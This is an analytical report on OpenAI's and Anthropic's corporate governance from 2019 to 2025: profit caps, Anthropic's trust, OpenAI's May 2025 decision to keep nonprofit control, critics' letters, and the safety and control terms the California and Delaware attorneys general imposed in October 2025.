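Caps on profits were supposed to weaken the financial motive, but Weiss thinks they did this poorly. Large technology companies invest in AI startups partly to get early access to technology and to sell their own services, and a cap on returns doesn't limit those benefits. He also argues that capped investors care less about the long run. Suppose an investor's stake is certain to be worth $1 billion after an early release, while waiting for better safety tests gives it an even chance of being worth $3 billion or $600 million. Without a cap, waiting is worth $1.8 billion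 on average, so the investor should prefer to wait. With a cap of $1 billion, waiting is worth only $800 million on average, so the investor should prefer the early release.

But a cap can also favor caution. If the early release were the gamble, with an even chance of earning $3 billion or nothing, a capped investor would much prefer a certain $1 billion from the careful strategy. The cap's effect depends on whether safety is the riskier choice for the business.

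It is also unclear how often the caps would have mattered. A cap of 100 times its $13 billion investment would have let Microsoft receive $1.3 trillion. OpenAI had planned lower multiples for later investors, so Microsoft's real limit may have been much lower. Hedley pointed out that investors wanted the caps removed, which suggests that they expected the caps to reduce their returns.

A more direct solution would be to tie employees' pay to safety, giving them more shares if the company met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But whoever measured safety would have great power over everyone's pay. Such awards also typically run for about three years, and some of the harms could take much longer to appear.

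### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees chose a different structure when they founded Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of its shares whose only role is to elect directors. Under Anthropic's May 2024 charter, those shares elect three of the five directors once the company has raised $6 billion and eight months have passed. TIME reported that Google and Amazon alone had invested about that much by the spring of 2024, so the trust should have been able to choose a majority by 2025.

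| | OpenAI, 2019–2025 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit's existing directors | The trust chooses three, investors one, and founders and employees one |
| What the directors must do | Put the mission first | Balance the mission, shareholders' profits and the interests of others affected |
| Who can enforce the mission | Attorneys general and the nonprofit's directors | Large shareholders |
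| Whether investors can remove the mission's representatives | No | Yes, with a large enough majority |

Anthropic's board appointed the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and groups of long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. Those shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the business, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allow something profitable and unsafe. Anthropic has no equivalent of an attorney general, who can act for the public without owning shares.

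Anthropic's investors also have what Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. A large majority of shareholders can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed, although the full details aren't public. Fried and Reiter expect this to discourage the trustees from a confrontation like the one at OpenAI, but accept that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

On paper, then, OpenAI's old structure protected the mission better than Anthropic's does. It is much harder to say which worked better in practice, because Anthropic's trust has not faced a public test like the one in November 2023. The trust may soon face a new kind of pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June 2026 to sell shares to the public, and Hart and Zingales had scattered public shareholders in mind when they described amoral drift.

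Older companies are only a limited guide. Foundations control many European businesses, which researchers have found to be fairly profitable and possibly better at keeping to a mission. But Fried and Reiter argue that at companies such as Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, the foundation and the investors want largely the same thing. They see much more conflict between the two at an AI company whose mission could require it to withhold its most valuable product.

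### Competitors without a charity in control

Musk's company xAI was a public benefit corporation but gave up that status and became an ordinary corporation, which shows how little the status can bind a company's owners. A for-profit company can generally make that change with its shareholders' approval, without persuading an attorney general that the change serves the public. OpenAI's nonprofit could not drop its purpose so easily. Legal form doesn't decide everything, though. Despite her complaints about OpenAI, her former employer, Campbell testified that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety.

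Competition limits what any of these structures can achieve. If OpenAI's board delays a model for two months, a rival can release a similar one in the meantime. Fried and Reiter expect companies without such directors to quickly take whatever business the others give up, so they see little benefit to society in having such directors at one or two firms. Alan Rozenshtein, one of the podcast's hosts, asked Hedley why OpenAI's structure mattered if Google might well reach AGI first.

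Hedley replied that OpenAI still had a good chance of being first, and that its founders had meant it to set an example. When one company publishes its testing plans or gives a government early access to a model, others come under pressure to do the same. This is plausible for practices that cost little, but much less so for an expensive delay, because a competitor that copies the delay gives up the advantage of going ahead.

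Weiss is also skeptical of asking more companies to adopt these structures, since they may drive away the money and talent needed to develop AI responsibly. That is a reasonable objection to making every AI startup put a charity in charge, but a weaker reason to let OpenAI's charity give up control, because OpenAI had already used its structure to attract donors and staff. For the wider industry, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recommends government action instead. It concludes that people who believe AI seriously threatens society should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements.

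## What did OpenAI concede in May 2025, and what did it keep?

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI said its nonprofit would keep control of the business, abandoning the part of its plan that the former employees had opposed most. It kept most of the December plan, however, and did not explain what the nonprofit's control would consist of. For the next two weeks, OpenAI and its critics argued mostly about what "control" meant.

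### The announcement

OpenAI (2025) published a short statement by Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, with a letter from Altman to employees. Together they promised four things:

- The nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business.
- The capped-profit company, by then a limited liability company (LLC), would become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit.
- The nonprofit would become a large shareholder in the PBC, with a stake whose size independent financial advisers would support.
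- Ordinary stock for everyone would replace the capped-profit structure.

The only new promise OpenAI made in May 2025 was that the nonprofit would keep control. It had already announced in December 2024 that the for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and that the nonprofit would hold shares in it. In May it also confirmed press reports from around that time that it would end the caps on investors' profits.

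| | Structure since 2019 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit | The PBC's directors | The PBC's directors |
| Who chooses the PBC's directors | There is no PBC | Not specified | The nonprofit |
| What the people in charge must do | Put the mission first | Balance the mission, profit and the interests of others affected | The same as in December |
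| Limits on investors' profits | Yes | Probably none | None |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | A capped stake, plus all profits above the caps | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares |

Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He presumably meant that competition would stop any single company from earning the enormous profits that the caps were meant to limit. If so, the caps would rarely have limited anyone's returns, and keeping them would have cost investors little. Simplicity is a better reason for removing them. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that Altman called a PBC a "more understandable structure" and said more capital would make it easier to buy other companies. OpenAI did remove the caps. According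 to the company, all stockholders, including the nonprofit, have shared in any gains in proportion to their holdings since October 2025.

Taylor declined to say how large the nonprofit's stake would be, but he told reporters in May that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who at first would probably be the members of its own board. *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) put the stake at more than $100 billion that September.

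Altman also planned to consult a new commission on the nonprofit's charitable work. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* that OpenAI had appointed the commission's members in April, just when it needed support for removing the nonprofit's control. The members were to advise on how the nonprofit could help in areas like health and education, but they had no role in deciding which models OpenAI released.

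Taylor called the new structure "extremely close" to the existing one, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI dials back conversion plan, nonprofit to retain control*. Altman called it a compromise that left investors happy enough to keep funding the company. Hedley told Frazier and colleagues that it was hardly a concession. The Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which would help fend off a takeover by Musk. Hedley guessed, cynically by his own account, that OpenAI had repackaged this idea as a major change.

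He may be right about where the idea came from, but OpenAI had made no commitment in February, and in December it had written that the PBC would run and control the business. In May it promised publicly that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it did so while two attorneys general were reviewing the plan, which made the promise much harder to take back.

Investors seemed untroubled. SoftBank could reclaim $10 billion of its $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed, but its finance chief said that "nothing has really changed", according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. SoftBank may have thought that the nonprofit's new control was too weak to matter, which would support Hedley. Or it may have mainly wanted ordinary shares and cared less about who chose the directors, which would support the open letter's argument that OpenAI could change its capital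 structure without taking control from the nonprofit.

### What news reports got wrong

OpenAI dropped only its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The business had been for-profit since 2019, and it was about to become a more ordinary for-profit company with no limit on investors' returns. Many reports made the change sound larger than it was. Fortune (2025) wrote that the plan to turn OpenAI into an independent for-profit company "was scrapped", and ProMarket (2025) ran a headline about OpenAI abandoning its move to for-profit status. Even Semafor's report on the critics' objections, *OpenAI’s for-profit plan switch isn’t enough, opponents say* (2025), refers to OpenAI "abandoning its for-profit plan".

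The authorities in California and Delaware had not yet approved the new plan, although The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) lists it as approved. The mistake is understandable because Taylor thanked both attorneys general for their part in the decision, but he also wrote that the conversations would continue. Bonta's office told O'Brien and Beaty that the review "remains an ongoing matter". Jennings said she would check that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control over the for-profit entity", according to Transformer's *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?*.

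Jennings did not issue her statement of no objection until 28 October, according to Delaware News' *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). Microsoft reportedly also had the right to block the restructuring and was still negotiating. So in May, no outside party whose consent mattered had agreed to the plan, and critics still had time to influence its terms.

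### Running a company and electing its directors

On the day of the announcement, Hedley asked whether OpenAI's commercial goals would remain legally subordinate to its charitable purpose, and who would own the technology. A week later, he and four others from the Not for Private Gain group wrote to Jennings and Bonta again. Tong (2025), in *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan*, dates this letter (the May letter) to 12 May.

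The other signatories were Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Nathan Calvin of Encode, and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor. Hedley was the only signatory who had worked at OpenAI, so the May letter had much narrower support from former staff than the April one.

The five wrote that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but was mostly the same as the old one. They argued in Not For Private Gain (2025) that OpenAI was using one word for two very different powers.

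The nonprofit owned a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, that managed the business. This gave the nonprofit management control, the power to run a company's affairs directly, so its directors could postpone a model, cancel a product or dismiss an executive.

Even a shareholder with most of the votes normally can't do any of this. Shareholders elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on major transactions such as mergers. The directors, and the executives they appoint, make the other decisions. The signatories quoted a 2005 ruling, *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court described shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form".

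The signatories gave three reasons why the difference mattered.

The capped-profit company's operating agreement, the contract that governs it, puts the mission and the Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the mission against profit unless its founding document says otherwise. The nonprofit could not change this duty by electing directors, because they would have the same duty as directors elected by investors. It also could not order the PBC's directors to follow the nonprofit's stricter duty.

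Electing directors gives the nonprofit less control than managing the company, and the nonprofit might not have had even the usual powers of a controlling shareholder. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors.

The attorneys general have authority over the nonprofit and could reach the business only through it. While the nonprofit managed the business, they could hold the nonprofit's directors responsible for what the business did, but if the nonprofit only elected the PBC's directors, they could hold it responsible only for how it used its votes. Only large shareholders could sue the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission.

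Calvin told Transformer that if the nonprofit appoints the directors and the PBC runs things, the nonprofit does not have control "in the meaningful sense".

OpenAI had barely described its plan, so the signatories assumed it would follow Delaware's default rules. Weiss, who appeared with Hedley on the podcast, thought this assumption made the comparison less useful. He said "defaults don't matter much" at a private company because shareholders and founders write their own rules. Recent changes to Delaware law had made it even easier to give shareholders powers that normally belong to the board. Hedley agreed that OpenAI could write stronger terms, but said it hadn't promised to. Their positions are compatible, and Weiss's point is a good reason to ask for specific terms before the deal closes.

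Weiss also thought that investors and Altman would have a lot of informal control whatever the documents said. The board's failure to keep Altman out in 2023 supports this view. Informal control makes the loss of formal power look less important, but it could also make that loss more worrying, because a board that struggles to use strong powers will probably do worse with weaker ones.

### A risky release under each structure

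Suppose OpenAI has a new model ready to sell. Its safety staff think there is a 2% chance that criminals could use it to shut down many hospitals' computer systems. They want three more months to test it and fix any problems they find, but the delay would cost the company $3 billion in sales.

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's directors ask whether releasing the model now would serve the mission. They consider the $3 billion only to the extent that the mission needs the money. If they decide against releasing it now, they order the company to wait.

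In the PBC, the directors make the decision. The nonprofit chose all of them, but they must weigh the danger to the public and the interests of others affected against the shareholders' $3 billion. They could still decide to wait, and a court would almost certainly accept that. But a court would probably also accept a decision that a 2% risk doesn't justify such a large loss.

If the PBC's directors choose to release the model and the nonprofit disagrees, the nonprofit can't order a delay as a shareholder. At most, it can replace the directors. The new directors would face the same 2% risk and $3 billion loss, and the same duty to balance them. According to a footnote in the May letter, they might feel obliged to make the same choice even if they expected to lose their seats. An attorney general could ask whether the nonprofit had used its votes properly, but could not directly challenge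 the PBC directors' decision.

In practice, the nonprofit would probably get its delay if it were determined enough. It could replace the PBC's directors with cautious ones, and most directors listen to a shareholder who can remove them. The signatories' argument matters more when the nonprofit's directors are less determined, or when the same people sit on both boards, as Taylor expected at first. Those people would have to put the mission first when acting for the nonprofit and balance it against profit when acting for the PBC. Only they would have the power to replace themselves if they made the wrong decision for the PBC.

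### The remedies in the May letter

The five signatories asked the attorneys general to require a change to the directors' duties and one of two ways to enforce it:

1. The PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, should say that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter. All other interests, including those of shareholders, would come second.
2. (a) A contract should give the nonprofit at least the powers it had over the capped-profit company, starting with the power to dismiss the PBC's directors and executives. OpenAI should not be able to weaken these powers later.
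2. (b) Otherwise, the certificate should set up some other form of enforcement, at least as independent and strong as supervision by the attorneys general.

The first remedy would change the result in the hospital example. Directors could no longer use the $3 billion to justify an early release that they believed endangered the mission, and neither could anyone the nonprofit chose to replace them. The remedy was also legally realistic, since Delaware lets a company put almost any lawful rule about its directors' powers in its certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI's investors had accepted a mission-first contract in 2019. Some investors might have resisted, because OpenAI was becoming a PBC to offer them something more conventional.

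Remedy 2(a) is concrete, although the signatories could not list all the powers they wanted to preserve, because OpenAI had not published the operating agreement. Remedy 2(b) is much vaguer because the signatories did not say who would appoint the enforcers or what the enforcers could order.

Rose Chan Loui, the nonprofit law expert at UCLA, told Transformer about other possible protections. The nonprofit could have a contractual right to veto decisions or govern future AGI, and investors could waive the right to sue if the company failed to maximize their profits. Limiting lawsuits would help cautious directors even if their formal duty stayed the same.

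The signatories did not ask OpenAI to keep the profit caps or the promise that AGI would belong to the nonprofit. They wrote that dropping these commitments could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors, but that a legally enforceable duty to the mission mattered more. This priority was sensible, because a company with uncapped profits can still have a duty to hold back a dangerous model, but it probably also made the caps easier for OpenAI to remove.

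In October the attorneys general obtained part of the first remedy. The PBC's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

### OpenAI's letter of 15 May

Three days after the May letter, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page letter, which Obsolete obtained and published. They were responding to the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which a separate coalition had accused OpenAI on 9 April of letting charitable assets be used for private profit, but they also answered some of the former employees' questions.

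The lawyers finally explained that control meant the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for significant decisions, such as changing the mission or selling the company. Hedley had told Frazier and colleagues that the nonprofit would most likely be able to appoint directors but not dismiss them, which proved wrong. OpenAI also said that independent directors would remain a majority on the nonprofit's board, a point the May letter had listed as unknown. The lawyers did not mention any power to dismiss executives or stop a model's release.

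They also confirmed the signatories' main objection by writing that the PBC's directors "must balance three interests", including the shareholders'. Yet they claimed that the PBC would pursue the mission under the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". They had undermined this comparison a few pages earlier by reminding Bonta that the capped-profit company's duty to the mission took precedence over making a profit.

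Whitmer told Obsolete he was glad that the nonprofit could hire and fire directors, but he called this "a far cry" from the direct control the nonprofit already had. He also objected that enforcement would move from public officials to self-interested shareholders. This second objection is mostly right, but one of those shareholders would be the nonprofit, which would still have a duty to the mission. It could presumably sue the PBC's directors, and an attorney general could press it to do so. But the court would consider only whether the directors had balanced the interests properly, not whether they had put the mission first.

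The lawyers defended OpenAI against the petition with three legal arguments:

- The nonprofit had not lost its charitable assets. It transferred some to the capped-profit company in 2019, but it received a stake that an independent valuation found to be worth the same.
- A charity may pursue its mission through a for-profit company. The lawyers' example was the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser.
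- The petitioners wanted Bonta to stop a plan that OpenAI no longer had, and to value the nonprofit's assets as if it were giving up control.

The Mozilla example shows that the basic arrangement is lawful, which few critics of the restructuring disputed. It is less helpful on the balance between mission and profit, because the lawyers described Google and Yahoo as companies that had worked with Mozilla, not as its shareholders. The last argument is the best of the three, but it works only if the power to choose directors counts as keeping control. If it does, it makes little sense to demand that the nonprofit be paid for losing control.

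The lawyers were less fair when they accused the petitioners of falsely claiming that OpenAI wanted to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. As Obsolete pointed out, that was the publicly understood plan when the coalition wrote its petition. OpenAI changed the plan almost four weeks later.

### Investors who stayed away

Obsolete saw some tension between the lawyers' claim that many investors had declined to invest and a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since some investors may stay away while others offer more than the company wants to accept. Still, if OpenAI had to turn down money, it was not obviously short of funding, at least for that round.

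Altman had also sounded much less worried ten days earlier. He told reporters that plenty of investors liked the business but didn't care about or appreciate the mission, and that he was "happy not to have their money". He may have meant different investors than the lawyers did.

### Critics and Musk

Musk's name appears nearly twenty times in the letter, by Obsolete's count, although he had not signed the petition. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors had "sponsored a false narrative" for commercial reasons, and that the petitioners' legal positions echoed those of competitors. Musk did have a commercial motive, but the petitioners' arguments about charity law aren't wrong just because a competitor also makes them.

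The Not for Private Gain group replied that it was independent of OpenAI's other critics. It said no signatory of its letters worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from competitors, including Musk. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, complained that OpenAI was implying that his members were working with Musk while it was also emailing them directly. In those emails, OpenAI had proposed a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals".

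The lawyers also quoted the twelve former employees' court brief, which they introduced as a filing in support of Musk. They quoted its praise of the 2019 structure, including its description of that structure as a "fundamental safeguard" against straying from the charitable mission. The quotation supports OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control, but it is also a good argument against the December plan, which would have removed that safeguard.

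The lawyers had said there was "zero support" for the claim that employees backed Altman in November 2023 only for money. A former employee who had signed the staff letter supporting him, and whom Obsolete did not name, called this a "blatant lie" and said that people had millions of dollars at stake in a share sale. The former employee also said that many colleagues didn't trust Altman even then, but thought the company would die if they didn't sign. This is evidence that money mattered a lot, though wanting to save the company is not a purely financial motive.

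The same person called the nonprofit's board "packed with a supermajority of Sam loyalists". OpenAI's lawyers listed eight independent directors, and cited a stronger conflict of interest policy and a whistleblower hotline as improvements since 2023. Outsiders could not easily check how willing those directors were to oppose Altman. Fidji Simo's departure from the board did raise doubts. She had joined in March 2024 and had just stepped down to become OpenAI's chief executive of applications, reporting to Altman. The board's independence from Altman was especially important under the May plan, because the nonprofit's control depended on directors being willing to dismiss the people running the PBC.

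## What terms did the attorneys general impose in October 2025?

OpenAI and the two attorneys general negotiated from May until October 2025, mostly in private. OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept strong powers over safety and much weaker ones over the rest of the business. It exchanged its claim on profits above the investors' caps for a stake worth about $130 billion.

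### The months before the deal

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, an online archive of concerns about OpenAI's governance, leaders and safety practices. One part covers conflicts of interest among the directors. OpenAI had just told Bonta that most of its directors were independent. Not For Private Gain later cited the archive when it objected that some of the directors OpenAI called independent had ties to the company through other organizations.

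In August more than a hundred people and organizations, including several former employees, signed *An Open Letter to OpenAI*. They complained that OpenAI was making a deal on humanity's behalf without letting humanity see the terms. They asked whether the mission would still legally come before profit, whether the nonprofit would keep management control, whether its directors would receive shares, and what would happen to the profit caps, AGI and the Charter. They also wanted to see the capped-profit company's operating agreement and any estimates of the profits above the caps, because nobody outside OpenAI could work out what the nonprofit was giving up without them.

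OpenAI meanwhile used its litigation with Musk to demand documents from some of its critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had signed the May letter, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project received a subpoena too. Calvin thought OpenAI was trying to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind all of them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was reasonable to ask who was funding Encode, since it had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit.

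OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Encode had supported part of Musk's motion. But Encode had already told the court that nobody else had paid for its brief, and OpenAI didn't need anyone's messages with legislators to ask about funding. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

### What the attorneys general agreed to

Jennings and Bonta conditionally agreed not to object to the restructuring, but they did not approve it. Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, and her office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described investigating for a year and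 a half and listed three results: OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, give priority to safety, and stay in California.

Bonta's terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed on 27 October. The next day, Jennings set out largely the same terms in a Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions.

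The memorandum is a contract between Bonta and the nonprofit. It has no end date, neither side can terminate it alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, so he could presumably reopen the matter if it had not. The terms are therefore much harder to drop than OpenAI's earlier promises. For example, OpenAI's own commitment since 2019 to have a majority of independent directors became an obligation to two states.

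### Safety and security decisions

In the May letter, Not For Private Gain had asked for the PBC's directors to put the mission first in every decision. The attorneys general required this only for decisions on "safety and security issues". On those issues, the directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests or anything else besides the mission.

In the earlier example, more testing of a model that might help criminals attack hospitals would cost $3 billion in sales. The PBC's directors could no longer weigh that loss to shareholders against the danger. They could still argue that OpenAI needs the money to pursue the mission, as the nonprofit's directors could have argued under the 2019 structure. A board that sincerely believes humanity is safer with OpenAI in the lead could justify a lot of risk that way. The rule removes one reason for an early release, probably the most tempting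 one, but doesn't guarantee a delay.

If the PBC's directors decide to release the model anyway, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safety measures or halt the release, even where the "applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI sets those thresholds itself in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release.

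The nonprofit already had a Safety and Security Committee, and the attorneys general added protections for it. OpenAI can't move the committee to the public benefit corporation (PBC), which must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC. He may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety.

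The scope of the approval right is unclear. The memorandum defines it by "current practice" and by a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. Almost a year after the deal, OpenAI had not published the resolution or the new contract, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Bonta, at least, is entitled to a copy of the contract.

The phrase "safety and security" is also vague. It includes everything the SSC decides, so the committee can probably bring a doubtful case under the mission-only rule by taking it up. If the committee doesn't take it up, the PBC's directors may go back to balancing the mission against profit. Whether to test a model for biological risks is clearly a safety decision. Whether to lobby against a safety law may not be, and Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying. Decisions about how many researchers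 to assign to safety work, or how fast to build new data centers, might or might not count. A separate term requires OpenAI to keep reducing the risks to teenagers and others but sets no standard for doing so.

### Staff and information for the nonprofit

The attorneys general required the PBC to give the nonprofit, without charge, the help it reasonably needs for its mission, because a few part-time directors can't examine a frontier model by themselves. That help includes employees, research, intellectual property and the AI models. If the nonprofit and the PBC disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

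This may be the most underrated term in the California Department of Justice's memorandum. For example, the SSC could ask for ten of the PBC's researchers to spend two months trying to make a new model misbehave. The PBC might object that it needs them for its next product, but the nonprofit's board would make the final decision on whether the request was reasonable. The nonprofit would not have to raise money for the work or hire rare specialists away from a company that could pay them far more.

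Researchers on loan from the PBC may be reluctant to embarrass the managers they will soon work for again, so the nonprofit would still need some staff of its own. Someone on the nonprofit's board also has to ask for the help, but nearly all the board's members are directors of the PBC, which would have to supply it.

### Appointing and removing the PBC's directors

The nonprofit's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's certificate also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

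Investors could use this gap to remove directors they thought cared too much about the mission, but the division of shares would have made that difficult. When the deal closed, the nonprofit had 26% of the shares, Microsoft had about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. If every share carries one vote on removal, the other shareholders together had 74% of the votes and needed about 67%. To remove a director the nonprofit supported, they would have needed about nine-tenths of their combined votes, including Microsoft's. They could then have removed at most two of the PBC's seven directors in a year, and the nonprofit would have chosen the replacements.

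The protection weakens if OpenAI issues new shares and the nonprofit's percentage falls. With the nonprofit at 10%, about three-quarters of the other shares would be enough. Even an unsuccessful campaign could make a director more careful about upsetting investors.

The overlap between the two boards is a bigger problem. Seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, including Altman, also joined the PBC's board. Directors who think the PBC has taken too large a risk will usually have taken part in the decision, so removing the people responsible could mean removing themselves. Not For Private Gain warned that the nonprofit's power over the PBC's board would be "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the PBC. The power would then mostly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

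OpenAI says it shares directors to "avoid fragmented governance". This reason has some merit, because the old board's main weakness was often not knowing what the company was doing, and directors who attend the PBC's meetings will know more. But Kolter's arrangement gives a director the same information without a second loyalty to the PBC, and OpenAI could have extended it to everyone on the nonprofit's board.

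The attorneys general addressed the overlap only partly. They gave OpenAI a year to have a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board, but directors who sit on both boards would still hold a large majority. Those directors must also take annual training on the duties they owe to each board. One of the trainers is the PBC's own chief compliance officer, who may have a conflict of interest in explaining when directors should overrule the PBC.

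### Giving up control later

The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of action, including changing the PBC's stated mission, selling the company or its material assets, changing its governance guidelines, and issuing most kinds of new shares that can vote on directors. The restriction on new shares prevents investors from diluting the nonprofit's power unless the nonprofit's board agrees.

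Under the California Department of Justice's terms, the nonprofit controls the PBC for as long as it holds the Class N shares, but the nonprofit's board can decide to give them up. The nonprofit must give Bonta at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a material reduction in the rights of those shares. He may hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

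The right to notice doesn't give Bonta a veto. If he objected, he would presumably have to persuade a court that the directors were breaching their duty to the mission. Three weeks is also very little time for a question that took his office a year and a half in 2024 and 2025, though the period starts only when OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. The terms make a second attempt to end the nonprofit's control slower and more public than the first, but they don't rule it out.

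### The Charter

The attorneys general also addressed the Charter. Bonta's memorandum requires the PBC to "publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware Department of Justice went slightly further, saying that the PBC would use those principles. Not For Private Gain treated this as adoption of the whole Charter, including the stop-and-assist commitment. It quoted a lawyer in Jennings's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

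The concession is useful but not very strong. As the November statement acknowledged, the stop-and-assist commitment would be legally binding only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. OpenAI also still decides which rivals qualify for its help.

The mission-only rule might help here, since a decision to stop racing looks like a safety decision. If it is one, the PBC's directors would have to ignore the cost to shareholders. But they could equally call it a corporate strategy decision, and the published terms don't settle which description is right.

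The Charter, which Not For Private Gain valued highly, gave the attorneys general a second benefit. Under it, OpenAI might have to stop competing in order to fulfill its mission, so it can't define that mission as winning. This matters because OpenAI often describes its work as building useful AI, and a reader could easily conclude that the mission is to sell more of it.

### Independent directors and reports

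Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, which means they can't be employees or managers and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". This test is broader than the one Altman described to the Senate in 2023, which only considered whether a director owned equity in OpenAI. But the PBC's board decides who qualifies, so a director who runs a company that buys a lot from OpenAI could count as independent if the other directors agreed. Altman can't sit on the PBC's committees for audit and risk, pay, or nominations because only independent directors may.

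OpenAI must also keep the attorneys general informed. Members of one of the nonprofit's committees must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC must be available at least every quarter. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law doesn't normally require of a PBC. The memorandum doesn't specify what the report must contain, so OpenAI could probably comply with one that has little substance.

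It is harder to judge whether the terms strengthened or weakened the attorneys general's own position. They can now question only how the nonprofit appoints directors and uses its safety powers, and whether OpenAI is keeping the terms. Their old authority covered the whole business, but they had no regular meetings and no list of obligations to check. Not For Private Gain thought they might do more oversight in practice than before.

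### The 2019 structure, the 2024 plan and the result

This comparison is based mainly on the one in the November statement.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Runs it | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors, can remove them, and can halt a release |
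| What the attorneys general can oversee | The business, through the nonprofit | Almost none of the business | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and the October 2025 terms |
| Majority of independent directors | Promised | Not mentioned | Required |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The PBC, by default | The PBC, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Not mentioned | Still in the Charter, but not in the PBC's certificate |
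| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of the equity, by a 2023 press report, and all profits above the caps | Shares, reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant |

The nonprofit lost the most on AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI, and the nonprofit can no longer keep AGI off the market whenever that would be best for humanity. It can still halt an AGI system it thinks is dangerous, but it can't hold back a safe one for other reasons, such as the profits going to too few people. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss". But nonprofit control of AGI would have given investors good reason to question what they were buying, and Not For Private Gain accepted that such control would be hard to reconcile with selling shares to the public.

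### What the nonprofit received

The nonprofit's 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, was better than the deal rumored in January 2025, even allowing for the growth in OpenAI's value during the year. The press had reported that the nonprofit might get $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain put at 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. The value of the 26% stake implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, so the same percentages would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion.

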